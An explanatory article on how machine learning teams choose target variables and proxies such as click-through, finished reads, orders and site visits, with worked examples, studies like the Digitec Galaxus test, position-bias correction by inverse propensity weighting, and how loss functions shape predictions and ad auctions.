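# Choosing what a machine learning system optimises: target variables, proxies such as click-through, and their effects

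## How a model is trained to predict a chosen variable

A target variable is the recorded quantity that designers train a machine learning model to predict. On a news site it may be whether a reader clicked a headline, and in a hospital's planning software it may be what a patient's care cost over a year. Designers often care about something their records do not contain, such as whether the article interested the reader or how much care the patient needs, so they use a recorded quantity that seems to rise and fall with it. A target variable or metric used this way is called a proxy. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care for *Measurement as Bricolage*, and they trace many flaws in data science projects to how teams construct the target variable.

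### Learning from recorded cases

Models of this kind are trained by supervised learning, which uses past cases where the answer is already known. Each case, or training example, consists of features and a label. The features are facts that will also be available when the model makes a prediction, and the label is the target variable's value in that case. For a news site, one training example might be a headline shown once to one reader. Its features could include the words of the headline, the time of day and the topics the reader opened in the past week. Its label is 1 if the reader clicked and 0 if not.

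*Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a review chapter for particle physicists, introduces the method with an example in which the label is exactly what the physicists want to know. The model uses energy readings from a detector's sensors to predict whether an electron or a proton passed through. A simulator produces the training examples, so each label correctly names the simulated particle. A click label also correctly records whether someone clicked, but the site's editors may want to know something else.

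The model itself is a function, f, with adjustable internal numbers called parameters. Given the features x of a case, it returns a prediction f(x), for instance a 0.07 chance of a click. A loss function L(y, f(x)) compares the prediction with the label y and returns a number that grows with the error. Squared loss, (y − f(x))², is a common choice. If the reader did click, so that y = 1, a prediction of 0.9 has a loss of 0.01 and a prediction of 0.3 has a loss of 0.49. Training is the search for the parameters that make the average loss over n past examples as small as possible:

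minimise (1/n) × [L(y₁, f(x₁)) + L(y₂, f(x₂)) + … + L(yₙ, f(xₙ))]

The formula scores how far each prediction fell from the label and averages the scores over all past cases. Training searches for the parameters that make this average lowest. For neural networks, the search usually uses gradient descent, in which the training program repeatedly works out which slight change to each parameter would lower the average and makes that change. The y in the formula is the label. The formula has no term for a reader's interest or a patient's need, so the loss does not measure any gap between the label and what the designers wanted.

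A model with low loss on past cases is useful only if it also does well on new ones. A flexible model can fit chance patterns in its training data and then do badly elsewhere, a problem called overfitting. Developers therefore hold back a test set of examples not used in training and compute the model's average loss on it. Duarte and colleagues warn against using the test set to make any decision about the model, and reserve a third set of examples for those decisions. Even then, the test result is a reliable guide to future performance only if future cases resemble the recorded ones. The test labels also come from the same column of the log as the training labels, so testing a click model measures only how well it predicts clicks.

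### Four choices behind one system

Designers can separately choose the outcome of interest, the target variable, the loss function, and the rule that turns predictions into actions. A phrase such as "the algorithm optimises engagement", where engagement means recorded behaviour like clicking or sharing, doesn't distinguish between these four choices.

The outcome of interest is what the designers or the people affected want to happen, whether or not anyone records it. Google's guide for developers, *Framing an ML problem*, lists an ideal outcome and a model's goal for each of several hypothetical apps. For a mail app, the ideal outcome is to detect spam and the model's goal is to predict whether an email is spam, which is nearly the same thing. For a video app, the ideal outcome is to recommend useful videos, while the model's goal is to predict whether a user will click on a video. The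 videos users click on may also be the useful ones, but someone has to check. People can also disagree about which outcome they want. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) note in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that the goals behind a decision system often conflict, and that more data does not resolve this.

Once a team has chosen an outcome, it needs a column of data to serve as the target variable. A college that wants to raise "academic success" may use graduation, and a hospital system that wants to judge "quality of care" may use readmissions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), which gives both examples, uses the term "proxy-construct mismatch" for an imperfect fit between such a variable and the underlying concept. A variable can also be a good measure of too narrow a goal. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of college admissions,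 where it is tempting to reduce the purposes of higher education to admitted students' future grades.

Some mismatches are harder to spot because the variable the model predicts and the one the user cares about share a name. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, argues that decision makers typically want to predict counterfactual outcomes, or what would happen under circumstances that may differ from the actual ones. A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient may want to know how that patient would fare untreated. The hospital's records show how earlier patients fared under whatever treatment they received. Both quantities might be called "risk of death", but a model trained on the records predicts only the risk under the treatment patients received.

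The loss function determines how much each error counts during training. Squared loss pulls predictions towards the average label, and other loss functions pull them towards other summaries of the same labels. Practitioners tend to use the same terms for this choice and the choice of target. Google's *Rules of Machine Learning* defines a metric as a number that developers care about, whether or not the system optimises it directly, and an objective as a metric that the algorithm is meant to optimise. An objective in this sense involves both a label and a formula for scoring errors, so a team that has changed its objective may have changed either one.

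A prediction of 0.07 does nothing until some rule attaches an action to it. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the purpose of prediction is almost always decision making, and the best cut-off for a yes-or-no decision depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. If a correct decision costs nothing, the rule is to act when

(chance that the event happens) ÷ (chance that it does not) ≥ (cost of acting needlessly) ÷ (cost of failing to act)

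Suppose a news app predicts whether a reader would open an alert about a story. If its editors judge that a missed alert is four times as bad as a needless one, the app should send the alert whenever the predicted chance is at least 0.2, which is odds of 1 to 4. If they later decide that the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off rises to 0.5 and readers get fewer alerts, even though the model, its labels and its loss function haven't changed.

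This choice also includes which actions to consider, and that can matter more than the cut-off. In the pretrial systems that Mitchell and colleagues discuss, a model predicts whether an arrested person will miss a court date or commit a crime if released. Research on such systems often treats release and detention as the judge's only options, but a court could also send text-message reminders or help with transport and childcare. One court might therefore detain a person to whom another court would send reminders, even if the predicted chance of a missed hearing were the same.

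### Two headlines and two targets

Click-through rate (CTR) is the number of clicks on an item divided by the number of times a site showed it. In an invented example comparing CTR with another target, a news site shows headlines A and B 1,000 times each to similar readers. The site logs clicks and finished reads, which are visits in which the reader reached the end of the article.

| | Headline A | Headline B |
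|---|---|---|
| Times shown | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks | 100 | 60 |
| Click-through rate | 10% | 6% |
| Finished reads | 20 | 36 |
| Finished reads per showing | 2% | 3.6% |
| Finished reads per click | 20% | 60% |

If a very simple model is trained on clicks and its only feature is which of the two headlines the site showed, it must predict a single number p for headline A. Of the 1,000 examples with that headline, 100 have the label 1 and 900 have the label 0, so the average squared loss is 0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × p². This is 0.0925 at p = 0.05, 0.0900 at p = 0.10 and 0.1000 at p = 0.20. The loss is lowest at p = 0.10, which is the click-through rate. The same calculation for headline B gives 0.06.

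If we replace the click labels with labels for finished reads and change nothing else, the model predicts 0.02 for A and 0.036 for B. If the site puts the headline with the higher prediction first, B now appears above A, reversing the order produced by training on clicks.

If readers keep behaving as they did, over the next 10,000 showings of the top slot A would bring 1,000 clicks and 200 finished reads, while B would bring 600 clicks and 360 finished reads. By choosing clicks as the label instead of finished reads, the site's engineers would therefore gain 400 clicks and lose 160 finished reads.

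The two orders differ because the rate of finished reads is the click-through rate multiplied by the share of clickers who reach the end: 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 for A, and 0.06 × 0.60 = 0.036 for B. B's clickers are three times as likely to finish, which more than makes up for A's lead in clicks. If 40 per cent of clickers had finished either article, A would have led on both counts, with 40 finished reads against 24, and clicks would have been a good proxy for deciding the order. These figures come from a period when both headlines had equal exposure. The gap between clicks and finished reads may widen once a site ranks by clicks and writers adapt, a tendency known as Goodhart's law.

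Finished reads are also a proxy for reader satisfaction. Some readers finish a short article and feel cheated, and others leave a long one halfway because they have found what they came for. A publisher that earns its money from page visits might also have reasons to prefer the click model. The right target for a given site depends on what the site and its readers want.

### Accuracy and the choice of target

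Both headline models predict rates that match those in the log, and each would pass a test against its own labels on new showings to similar readers. More data would not make the models agree, because one predicts clicking and the other predicts finishing. Another million showings would only make the estimates of 10 and 6 per cent more precise and the site surer of A's lead in clicks.

Comparing the two models' losses doesn't show which target is better either. Averaged over both headlines, the squared loss is about 0.073 for the click model and 0.027 for the finished-read model, but finished reads are rarer than clicks, and squared loss is small for any rare event to which a model gives a low probability. A model could reach a loss of zero on a target that never occurred.

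*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) notes that nobody can observe the ideal target, so evaluators commonly pick one reasonable proxy and compute a model's error as if the proxy were the ideal. The result can depend heavily on which proxy they pick, and it is unclear how well a model would have to score on a proxy to pass. The most serious problem the paper raises is that an algorithm could pass such a check while strongly predicting something it should not track, such as race or gender.

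In practice, data scientists seem to favour what is easy to score. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed data scientists who weighed validity, meaning whether a model assesses the concept they intended, against predictive performance, simplicity, cost and ease of transfer to other settings. Several had fixed cut-offs for performance. One went ahead with a project only if the model scored above 0.7 on a standard scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They were more willing to compromise on validity, and Guerdan and colleagues suggest that this is because performance can be expressed as a single number, while validity requires several kinds of evidence. The study covered only fifteen people, recruited through the researchers' own professional networks, so it does not show how common this is.

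One of the fifteen was building an automatic essay scorer with a six-point scale, and began with the best-known evaluation metric in the field. The model that did better on that metric never gave the top mark. Some students would not accept this and submitted the same essay 30 or even 60 times.

Developers are often told to judge a model by results outside the model. Google's *Measuring success* advises teams to track business metrics as well as model metrics, because good model metrics do not guarantee better business metrics. This advice is sound but limited. One of the guide's two examples of a business metric is click-through rate, so a news site following the guide could train on clicks, put headline A first, and record success on both measures when its click-through rate rose, despite getting 16 fewer finished reads for every 1,000 showings.

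## Choosing the variable: clicks, purchases, time spent or survey answers

The editors of a news site may want readers to find articles worth their time, but logs don't record whether readers do. Before training a model, a team has to state the outcome it wants, list the recorded variables that might stand for it, and judge how closely each one does. Researchers use the term "problem formulation" for this process of turning a broad goal into a question that can be answered by predicting a variable.

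If a goal stays vague, developers tend to define it by the data available. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, give the example of an employer who wants to hire "good" sales staff. By "good" the employer may mean personable, but sales figures are easier to monitor, so the model ends up predicting each applicant's sales.

### From lead quality to credit scores

Passi and Barocas draw on six months of fieldwork in 2017 at a large American e-commerce company, where one of them worked as a data scientist. They followed a project at a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which collects the details of people with poor credit who want a car loan and sells these "leads" to car dealers. The project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so dealers would keep buying them.

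Staff disagreed about what made a lead good, but they agreed that a good one brought the dealer business. They settled on defining a good lead as someone a given dealer could finance. Dealers' past loan decisions would have been a natural label, but few dealers shared them, so the team turned to credit scores. CarCorp had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges. Market research suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved someone's chance of a loan, so the team chose to predict whether a lead's score was above that. Many of the known scores fell in the range 476 to 525, which spans the cut-off, and the best models for these leads did only slightly better than chance. The company eventually halted the project.

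Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies. The credit score stood for the dealer's decision, which stood for whether the person could get finance, which stood for the quality of the lead. Each link can weaken the relationship between the first and last variables. Suppose each of the three links has a correlation of 0.8, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. If the errors at each link are unrelated to the earlier variables, the correlation between the first and last variables is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

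The choice of target also affected who might get a loan. A model of dealers' decisions would have sent each person to the dealer most likely to accept them, so almost everyone would have had some chance, but it would also have carried forward any bias in dealers' past decisions. With the cut-off at 500, people below it might never have reached a dealer, even though some dealers may have financed such people before. The team did not explicitly debate these consequences, and Passi and Barocas found that cost and available data shaped the project much more.

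The data scientists Guerdan and colleagues interviewed also made do with existing data. Some switched to another candidate target when a model could not predict the original well enough, and some combined several outcomes into a single variable to cover more of what they wanted.

### Checking whether a variable measures the outcome

Social scientists have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or social status. They call such a thing a construct, and they call the rule for measuring it from observable data its operationalisation. A reader's interest in an article is a construct, and "the reader clicked" is one way to operationalise it. Construct validity is the extent to which the resulting measurements are meaningful and useful as measures of the construct. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) divides construct validity into seven aspects,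 which a news site could apply to clicks as follows.

| Aspect | Question to answer | Clicks as a measure of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the measurements look plausible? | Mostly, since people seldom open articles on subjects that bore them |
| Content validity | Does the variable capture all of the construct and nothing else? | No, since a click comes before the reader has seen the article |
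| Convergent validity | Do the measurements agree with validated measures of the same construct? | Compare clicks with readers' own ratings of the articles |
| Discriminant validity | Do they also track something they should not? | Check whether clicks mostly follow an article's position on the page |
| Predictive validity | Do they predict related facts that are not part of the measure? | See whether people who click on science stories later sign up for the science newsletter |
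| Hypothesis validity | Do they support interesting hypotheses about the construct? | See whether measured interest in politics rises before an election |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the measurements? | Watch whether writers start to produce misleading headlines |

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree that should be argued from several kinds of evidence. They also distinguish predictive validity from the usual test on held-out data. A model that predicts clicks can pass that test even if clicks don't predict anything else that interested readers do.

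Comparing one measure with another can also mislead when both have the same flaw. A tool that uses arrests to measure reoffending will probably agree with another tool that uses arrests, and both will miss crimes that led to no arrest. Similarly, a news site learns little about its readers' interest by checking its click counts against a popularity index that also depends on clicks.

A measure should also be reliable, meaning it gives similar results when the construct has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience whose school district rated him using changes in his students' test scores. His rating was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the ratings probably also reflected something else.

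Different actions by the same user can be stronger or weaker evidence that the user valued an item. In an invented feed, suppose users value half of the items. They click on 30 per cent of the items they value and 20 per cent of the others, and they share 4 per cent of the items they value and 0.5 per cent of the others. The chance that a user values an item, given what the user did, is then:

after a click: 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.20) = 60 per cent

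after a share: 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.005) = 89 per cent

A share is much better evidence than a click, but 1,000 items shown would produce about 250 clicks and only 22 or 23 shares.

Platforms can't directly calculate how well an action such as a click indicates value, because nobody records which items users value. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried to estimate this on Twitter. They assumed that users hardly ever value a tweet if they choose "See less often" on it, and used this signal to work out what the other actions implied. In their model, a retweet was the best evidence of value, followed by a reply and then a click. They also compared recommendations chosen at random with those chosen by an algorithm, assuming that the algorithm's picks were more valuable. They warn that if the algorithm had been optimised for clicks, users might click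 more on its picks for reasons other than value.

### What each candidate records and misses

The candidates also differ in how quickly and how often a site can record them. Rates vary widely between sites, but the usual pattern is roughly this:

| Variable | How often recorded | How soon | Main sources of noise | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | Often | Seconds | Accidental taps, curiosity, position on the page | Everything after the item opens |
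| Viewing time | Whenever someone opens an item | Minutes | Tabs left open, differences in length | Whether the time was well spent |
| Completion | Whenever someone finishes an item | Minutes | Short items are easier to finish | Useful partial visits, and whether the user was satisfied |
| Purchase | Rarely | Minutes to weeks | Small numbers | Whether the buyer was pleased, and often purchases made offline |
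| Survey answer | Only when the site asks and the user replies | Minutes to days | Wording, mood, who chooses to reply | The views of people who do not reply |
| Later return | At most once per user in each period | Days to months | Habit, news events, rival sites | Which item brought the user back |

Survey answers come closest to what people would say they want, so some platforms use them as a ranking signal. Return visits may be closer to a site's long-term aims, but someone who comes back next week may have seen two hundred items this week, and the log doesn't show which ones influenced their return.

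Clicks have real advantages here. Each click belongs to one item and arrives within seconds, while an article is still news. Clicks are also plentiful, so a site can estimate click rates from few showings. Suppose a site shows two items n times each and wants the difference between their success rates, p and q, to be at least twice its standard error, a common rough test that the difference is more than chance. The number of showings each item needs is about

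n = 4 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

For the two headlines in the earlier example, n is about 370 for click-through rates of 10 and 6 per cent, and about 850 for finished reads, at 2 and 3.6 per cent. If the site instead counted new subscriptions, and these followed 0.1 per cent of showings of one headline and 0.15 per cent of the other, it would need about 40,000 showings of each, by which time the story might be a week old. A small site may therefore have to choose between a better measure and one it can estimate.

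### The Digitec Galaxus test

Online shops can check this trade-off directly, because they record both clicks and sales. In *Clicks Versus Conversion*, Weiss, Rosenbach and Eggenberger (2025) compared three target variables at Digitec Galaxus, the Swiss online retailer where they work. They tested them on the row of up to 16 "similar items" on each product's page. The system first finds products that shoppers tend to view in the same visit. A scoring model then predicts how likely each one is to succeed, and the page lists them from highest to lowest score, with minor adjustments.

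The team trained separate scoring models to predict clicks, additions to the shopping cart and orders. All three used XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and could draw on the same features, such as price, ratings and past sales. The training data came from the same twelve weeks in early 2025. For each model, the team kept only the recommendation blocks in which at least one item was clicked, added to the cart or ordered, depending on the target, and sampled from these until it had three million showings of individual items. This gave the click model 416,092 positive examples and the order model 470,868.

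Weiss and colleagues' claim that they switched only the training objective is nearly true, but they sampled separately for each label, so the models also learned from different sets of showings. Clicks usually provide more positive examples than orders, but this sampling gave the order model slightly more.

The team then ran an A/B test, which assigns users at random to versions of a system and compares the results. The test compared the three models with a baseline that sorted items by how often shoppers viewed them in the same visits. It began on 30 April 2025 and lasted twelve days, with about 1.8 million recommendation blocks for each of the four versions.

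The click model did not significantly raise clicks above the baseline. Weiss and colleagues think this is because the baseline, which already used shoppers' behaviour, captured most of the pattern in clicks. The order model caused a small but significant fall in clicks, yet it raised orders and the value of goods sold. Its gain in sales value was more than five times the click model's. The cart model also significantly raised cart additions, orders and sales value. Both the order and cart models beat the click model on all three measures.

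The direct comparison between the order model and the click model is more informative than the "five times" figure. Weiss and colleagues report no significant gain in sales value for the click model, and a ratio calculated by dividing by such a small and uncertain number can change a lot by chance. But the order model's advantage over the click model was statistically significant, and the company's earlier tests had given consistent results across countries and most product types.

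Similarity in shoppers' behaviour was the most important feature in all three models. After that, the click model relied most on customer ratings and an item's traffic, while the order model relied on whether the shopper had already seen the item and how well it had recently sold. Even so, the share of clicks that led shoppers to a product they had not seen in the previous 14 days was similar in every arm.

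Weiss and colleagues do not claim that their results will hold elsewhere. They tested one company, whose shops have very similar designs, and the test ran for less than two weeks, which was too short to account for seasonal changes. They also note that smaller shops may have too few orders to train on. At Digitec Galaxus, more click data no longer improved the click model, so the abundance of clicks was little further help. Sales value is the outcome that matters to the shop, and the test did not measure whether customers were happy with what they bought.

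### Clicks and site visits in display advertising

A shopper who buys from a row of recommendations has to click on an item first. But someone who sees a banner advertisement on another website may buy the product without ever clicking on the advertisement, so clicks can be a much worse proxy for purchases there. Dalessandro, Hook and colleagues studied this in *Evaluating and Optimizing Online Advertising*, using 58 campaigns from 2011 for well-known brands, from airlines to shoes. In almost half of the campaigns, fewer than one showing in a million led to a purchase. At one in a million, an advertiser would need 100 million showings to collect 100 purchases.

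For each campaign, an advertising firm showed banners to about 5,000 randomly chosen web browsers a day for between one and five months. It recorded which browsers clicked, which visited the brand's website and which made a purchase within seven days. Dalessandro and colleagues then trained one model on each label and tested how well each model predicted purchases. One of their measures was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen buyer above a randomly chosen non-buyer, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

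The models trained on clicks had an average AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing. Those trained on purchases averaged 0.53, and those trained on site visits did significantly better than both. If an advertiser had shown banners only to the fifth of browsers with the highest scores, the site-visit models would on average have found 1.61 times as many buyers as a random choice, compared with 1.21 times for the purchase models and 0.91 times for the click models.

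It may seem odd that a model trained on site visits could predict purchases better than one trained on purchases. The reason is that a model's expected error has two parts that depend on the choice of label:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise that no model can remove

Bias is the error that would remain even with unlimited data, and variance is the error that comes from a limited sample. Training on site visits instead of purchases introduces bias, because not everyone who visits a brand's website will buy, but it reduces variance, because visits are much more common. Suppose, in made-up units, that the purchase model has no bias and a variance of 9, while the site-visit model has a bias of 1 and a variance of 1. Leaving out noise, their errors are 9 and 2, so the site-visit model is more accurate. With 16 times as much data, both variances would shrink to a sixteenth. The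 errors would then be about 0.56 and 1.06, and the purchase model would be more accurate.

The campaigns are consistent with this explanation. The purchase models did worst in campaigns with few purchases, and the four campaigns with hundreds of purchases showed no sign that site visits worked better. Four campaigns are too few to show how many purchases it takes for the advantage to disappear. Digitec Galaxus, by contrast, had hundreds of thousands of orders to train on.

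Clicks were also more common than purchases, but they weren't useful because the people who clicked did not resemble the people who bought. In 42 of the campaigns, nobody who clicked went on to buy. Dalessandro and colleagues suggest that a small group of people produces many of the clicks, that some clicks are fraudulent, and that years of paying for clicks had encouraged advertisements that attract people unlikely to buy.

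Clicks have a further problem if an advertiser wants to know how many purchases an advertisement caused. The advertiser has to compare the chance that a person buys after seeing the advertisement with the chance that they buy without seeing it. Clicks cannot help to estimate the second chance, because nobody can click on an advertisement that never appeared. People can visit a brand's website whether or not they saw the advertisement, so visits could help to estimate both.

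This evidence is old, and all four researchers had ties to m6d, a company that sold targeted advertising. They chose campaigns with relatively high purchase rates and included no products sold only offline. Their results still show that when an outcome is rare, a proxy close to it can be a better label than the outcome itself, and that a common proxy can be useless.

### How people choose between relevance and accuracy

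Automated tools and coding assistants have made it easier to try many possible targets and see how well a model predicts each one. *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026) tested how this affects people's choices. The 48 participants were science and engineering students with some training in machine learning, and 33 had applied it to real problems. Each chose targets for two models, one to identify students whose mental health had suffered during the Covid-19 pandemic and one to identify those whose academic work had suffered. They could use any of ten survey variables, alone or in pairs, which gave 55 candidates for each model.

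The software trained a model for each candidate a participant tried and reported its sensitivity, the share of positive cases it found. Some participants received no recommendations. Others saw a list ranked by the models' performance, by relevance to the goal, or by a combination of the two. The software estimated relevance by using a language model to compare the candidate's wording with the goal's.

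People who saw no recommendations, and those who saw the list ranked by performance, chose targets that were easier to predict but less relevant. Guo and colleagues call this "performance bias". Without recommendations, participants tended to start with relevant candidates and then drift towards those with higher sensitivity. They did not seem to notice the loss of relevance, since participants in every group rated their final choice as moderately relevant on average. People who saw relevance scores chose more relevant targets and accepted lower sensitivity.

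Guo and colleagues judged the results by the same software relevance score that they showed some participants, which would be a serious weakness if it were the only measure. They therefore repeated the analysis using the participants' own comparisons of the candidates, and found the same pattern. They also chose the survey variables to make relevance and performance conflict, so the study doesn't show how often the two conflict in practice.

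Guo and colleagues leave open whether experienced professionals would behave the same way. Some of the data scientists interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues also dropped targets that were hard to predict, but they considered validity too, so the interviews don't answer the question. A team could guard against performance bias by ranking candidate targets by relevance before training any models, although neither study tested this.

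## From logs to predictions: labels and loss functions

Once a team has chosen a target variable, it has to label every training example. In a click model, these labels are ambiguous: a 0 can mean that the user looked at the item and decided against it or never scrolled far enough to see it, and a 1 can mean interest or an accidental click. Items that the site never showed don't appear in the log.

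### Items that users did not see

People are more likely to look at the top of a page than the bottom, so an item's position affects how many clicks it gets. Researchers call this position bias. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016), treat a click on a search result as the product of two chances:

chance of a click = chance that the user sees the slot × chance that a user who sees the item clicks on it

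In their basic model, the first chance depends only on the slot and the second only on the item and the user. A site that wants to know how appealing an item is can therefore divide the item's click rate by the chance that users saw it. This is called inverse propensity weighting, where "propensity" means the chance of being seen. Here is an invented example with two items:

| | Item in slot 1 | Item in slot 5 |
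|---|---|---|
| Clicks per 100 showings | 10 | 4 |
| Share of users who see the slot | 80% | 20% |
| Weight of each click | 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 | 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 |
| Estimated click rate among users who see the item | 0.125 | 0.20 |

The item in slot 5 has fewer than half as many clicks as the other, but it appeals to a larger share of the people who see it, so it should rank higher. The method works because, if users see a slot with probability v and click on what they see with probability a, each display produces v × a clicks on average, and dividing by v leaves a.

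Joachims and colleagues put these weights into a loss that depends only on how high the model ranks the items people clicked, so they don't have to decide whether a user rejected an unclicked item or failed to notice it. In simulations with known relevance ratings, a model trained on unweighted clicks hardly improved as the data grew, while the weighted model performed nearly as well as one trained on the ratings. The test favoured the weighted model because the simulated users followed the viewing model that the correction assumed.

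A site can estimate the chance that users see each slot by moving items between slots. Suppose it normally shows an item in slot 1, where 10 per cent of users click on it. For a small random group, it swaps that item with the one in slot 5, and 2.5 per cent of the group click on the item in its new position. The item is the same in both places, so users must see slot 5 about a quarter as often as slot 1. The site needs only this ratio, because multiplying every weight by the same number does not change the order of the items.

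Joachims and colleagues did this for seven days on a search engine for scientific articles, swapping the top result with one chosen at random from the first 21. They estimated that users saw the least visible slots about 12 per cent as often as the top one. They then trained a ranking model on about 7,000 clicks from 21 days of ordinary use. In a live comparison, it did significantly better than the engine's hand-tuned ranking.

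### When the correction fails

If the site in the example assumed that 40 per cent of users saw slot 5, when only 20 per cent did, it would estimate the lower item's appeal at 0.10 and still rank it below the other. If it assumed 5 per cent, it would estimate 0.80. In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, overestimating small probabilities of being seen still gave better results than no correction, but underestimating them could do harm.

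Sites that want to avoid experiments can try to estimate from their ordinary logs how likely users are to see each slot, but this tends to exaggerate the differences between slots, which is the harmful kind of error. As *Unconfounded Propensity Estimation for Unbiased Ranking* (2023) explains, a working system already places relevant items near the top, so the logs mix the effect of a slot with the quality of the items in it. Suppose 80 per cent of users see slot 1 and 25 per cent of those click a typical item there, while 20 per cent see slot 5 and 10 per cent of those click. The click rates are then 20 and 2 per cent. Someone who attributed the whole difference to viewing would count each slot-5 click ten times as heavily as a slot-1 click, when the correct figure is four because users see slot 1 four times as often.

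The right weights also vary between sites. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) used logs from a large search engine and set its weights from the click rates at each rank, with an adjustable setting for their overall spread. The weights rose from 1 for the top result to 2.51 for the tenth. On the scientific search engine, a click in one of the least visible slots would have counted about eight times as much as one at the top. The 2023 paper used fixed weights partly because real logs also contain invalid clicks and attacks, which can distort weights learned from the data.

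Very small viewing chances make click-rate estimates unreliable, even when the site knows those chances exactly. Suppose 1 per cent of users see an item far down the page, and a fifth of those who see it click. In 100 showings, the item will get no clicks about 82 per cent of the time, giving an estimated click rate of zero. Otherwise it will usually get one click, which counts as 100, giving an estimate of 1. The estimates average out at the true rate of 0.2, but nearly all of them are far from it. Engineers often reduce this variation by clipping, which means treating any viewing chance below some floor, such as 10 per cent, as equal to that floor. A single click then counts as 10 at most. The estimates vary much less, but they now average 0.02, a tenth of the true rate.

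Weighting the logged data cannot correct for items that users had no chance of seeing. A site can learn how users respond to such items only by showing some of them, for example in a slot reserved for random picks. Lenders and courts have a similar gap in their records, since they learn how people behave only after lending to them or releasing them.

### Accidental clicks and late purchases

Some clicks are mistakes, but if they are spread evenly they don't change the order of the items. Suppose users who see an item they want always click, and users who see one they don't want click by accident 10 per cent of the time. If 20 per cent of users want item A and 12.5 per cent want item B, the click rates among users who see them are:

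A: 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.28

B: 0.125 + 0.875 × 0.10 = 0.2125

Both figures are too high, but A's is still higher than B's. Joachims and colleagues prove a general version of this result for their ranking loss. The result depends on every item having the same accident rate. If B's picture sits beside a button that people often miss, and its accident rate is 20 per cent, its click rate rises to 0.30, which is higher than A's.

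Purchases pose a different problem because they can happen long after the click. A team has to decide how long to wait before it labels a click as "no purchase". Dalessandro and colleagues counted only purchases within seven days of the advertisement. For example, an advertisement for sofas and one for socks might each get 1,000 clicks. In the end 20 people buy a sofa, but only 8 of them within a week. Of the 15 people who buy socks, 14 do so within a week. With a seven-day window, the model learns purchase rates of 0.8 per cent for sofas and 1.4 per cent for socks, which puts them in the wrong order.

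Waiting longer fixes the labels but makes the data older. With a 90-day window, the newest example is three months old, so the model can't learn about a product that went on sale last week. The team could instead correct the count using the delays in past sales. If 40 per cent of sofa buyers usually buy within a week, the team can divide the 8 early purchases by 0.4 to get the full 20. This is the same arithmetic as for position bias and has the same weaknesses. During a sale people may buy sooner than usual, which would make the estimate too high. An hour after a click, when perhaps 1 per cent of the eventual purchases have been made, each purchase would count as 100.

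### What each loss function makes a model predict

After the labels, the team has to choose a loss function. For click labels, the usual choice is log loss. If the model predicts a click with probability q, the loss is −log q when the user clicks and −log(1 − q) when the user doesn't. If a share p of similar showings lead to a click, the average loss is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

To find the lowest point, we set the slope with respect to q to zero:

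−p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) = 0

This gives q = p, so log loss leads the model to predict the probability of a click. Squared loss does too. The slope of the average of (y − q)² with respect to q is −2 × (average of y − q), which is zero when q is the average label. For clicks, that average is the click-through rate, as in the earlier headline example.

Absolute loss is the size of the difference between the label y and the prediction q. If we raise q by a tiny amount, the loss grows by that amount for every label below q and shrinks by the same amount for every label above it. The total stops falling when there are as many labels below q as above it, so the prediction with the lowest total loss is the median, or middle value, of the labels.

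| Loss | Best single prediction | Clicks on 10 of 100 showings | Watch times of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 250 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | Probability | 0.10 | For yes-or-no labels only |
| Squared loss | Mean | 0.10 | 60 seconds |
| Absolute loss | Median | 0 | 15 seconds |

Absolute loss is useless for rare clicks because the median label is 0 for almost every item. It is a reasonable choice for watch times, but it can rank videos differently from squared loss. Suppose five people watched a second video for 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 seconds, so its mean and median are both 50. A model trained with squared loss would rank the first video higher, because its mean is 60 seconds. A model trained with absolute loss would rank the second higher, because the first video's median is only 15 seconds. This difference matters in practice because most real watch times are short and a few are much longer,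 according to *Multi-Granularity Distribution Modeling for Video Watch Time Prediction via Exponential-Gaussian Mixture Network* (2025).

Log loss and squared loss are both lowest on average when the model predicts the true click probability, but they weight errors differently when the model can't get every case right. Predicting 0.001 when the true probability is 0.002 and predicting 0.501 when it is 0.502 are both errors of 0.001, so squared loss penalises them equally. Log loss penalises the first nearly 200 times as heavily. That is closer to what an advertising company needs, since the first error makes an advertisement look half as valuable as it is.

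### Why advertising auctions need accurate probabilities

In many online advertising auctions, the advertiser pays only if someone clicks. The auction therefore ranks advertisements by the bid multiplied by the predicted chance of a click, which is the expected value of showing the advertisement once. Hummel and McAfee point out in *Loss Functions for Predicted Click-Through Rates in Auctions for Online Advertising* (2017) that an advertiser who bids $2 should beat one who bids $4 if its advertisement is more than twice as likely to get a click.

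Suppose the true click rates are 3 per cent for the $2 advertisement and 1 per cent for the $4 one. They are worth 6 cents and 4 cents per showing, so the first should win. Now suppose the model predicts 1.5 and 1.2 per cent. It has put the click rates in the right order, but the auction calculates values of 3 cents and 4.8 cents and picks the wrong advertisement. Each showing is then worth 2 cents less than it could have been.

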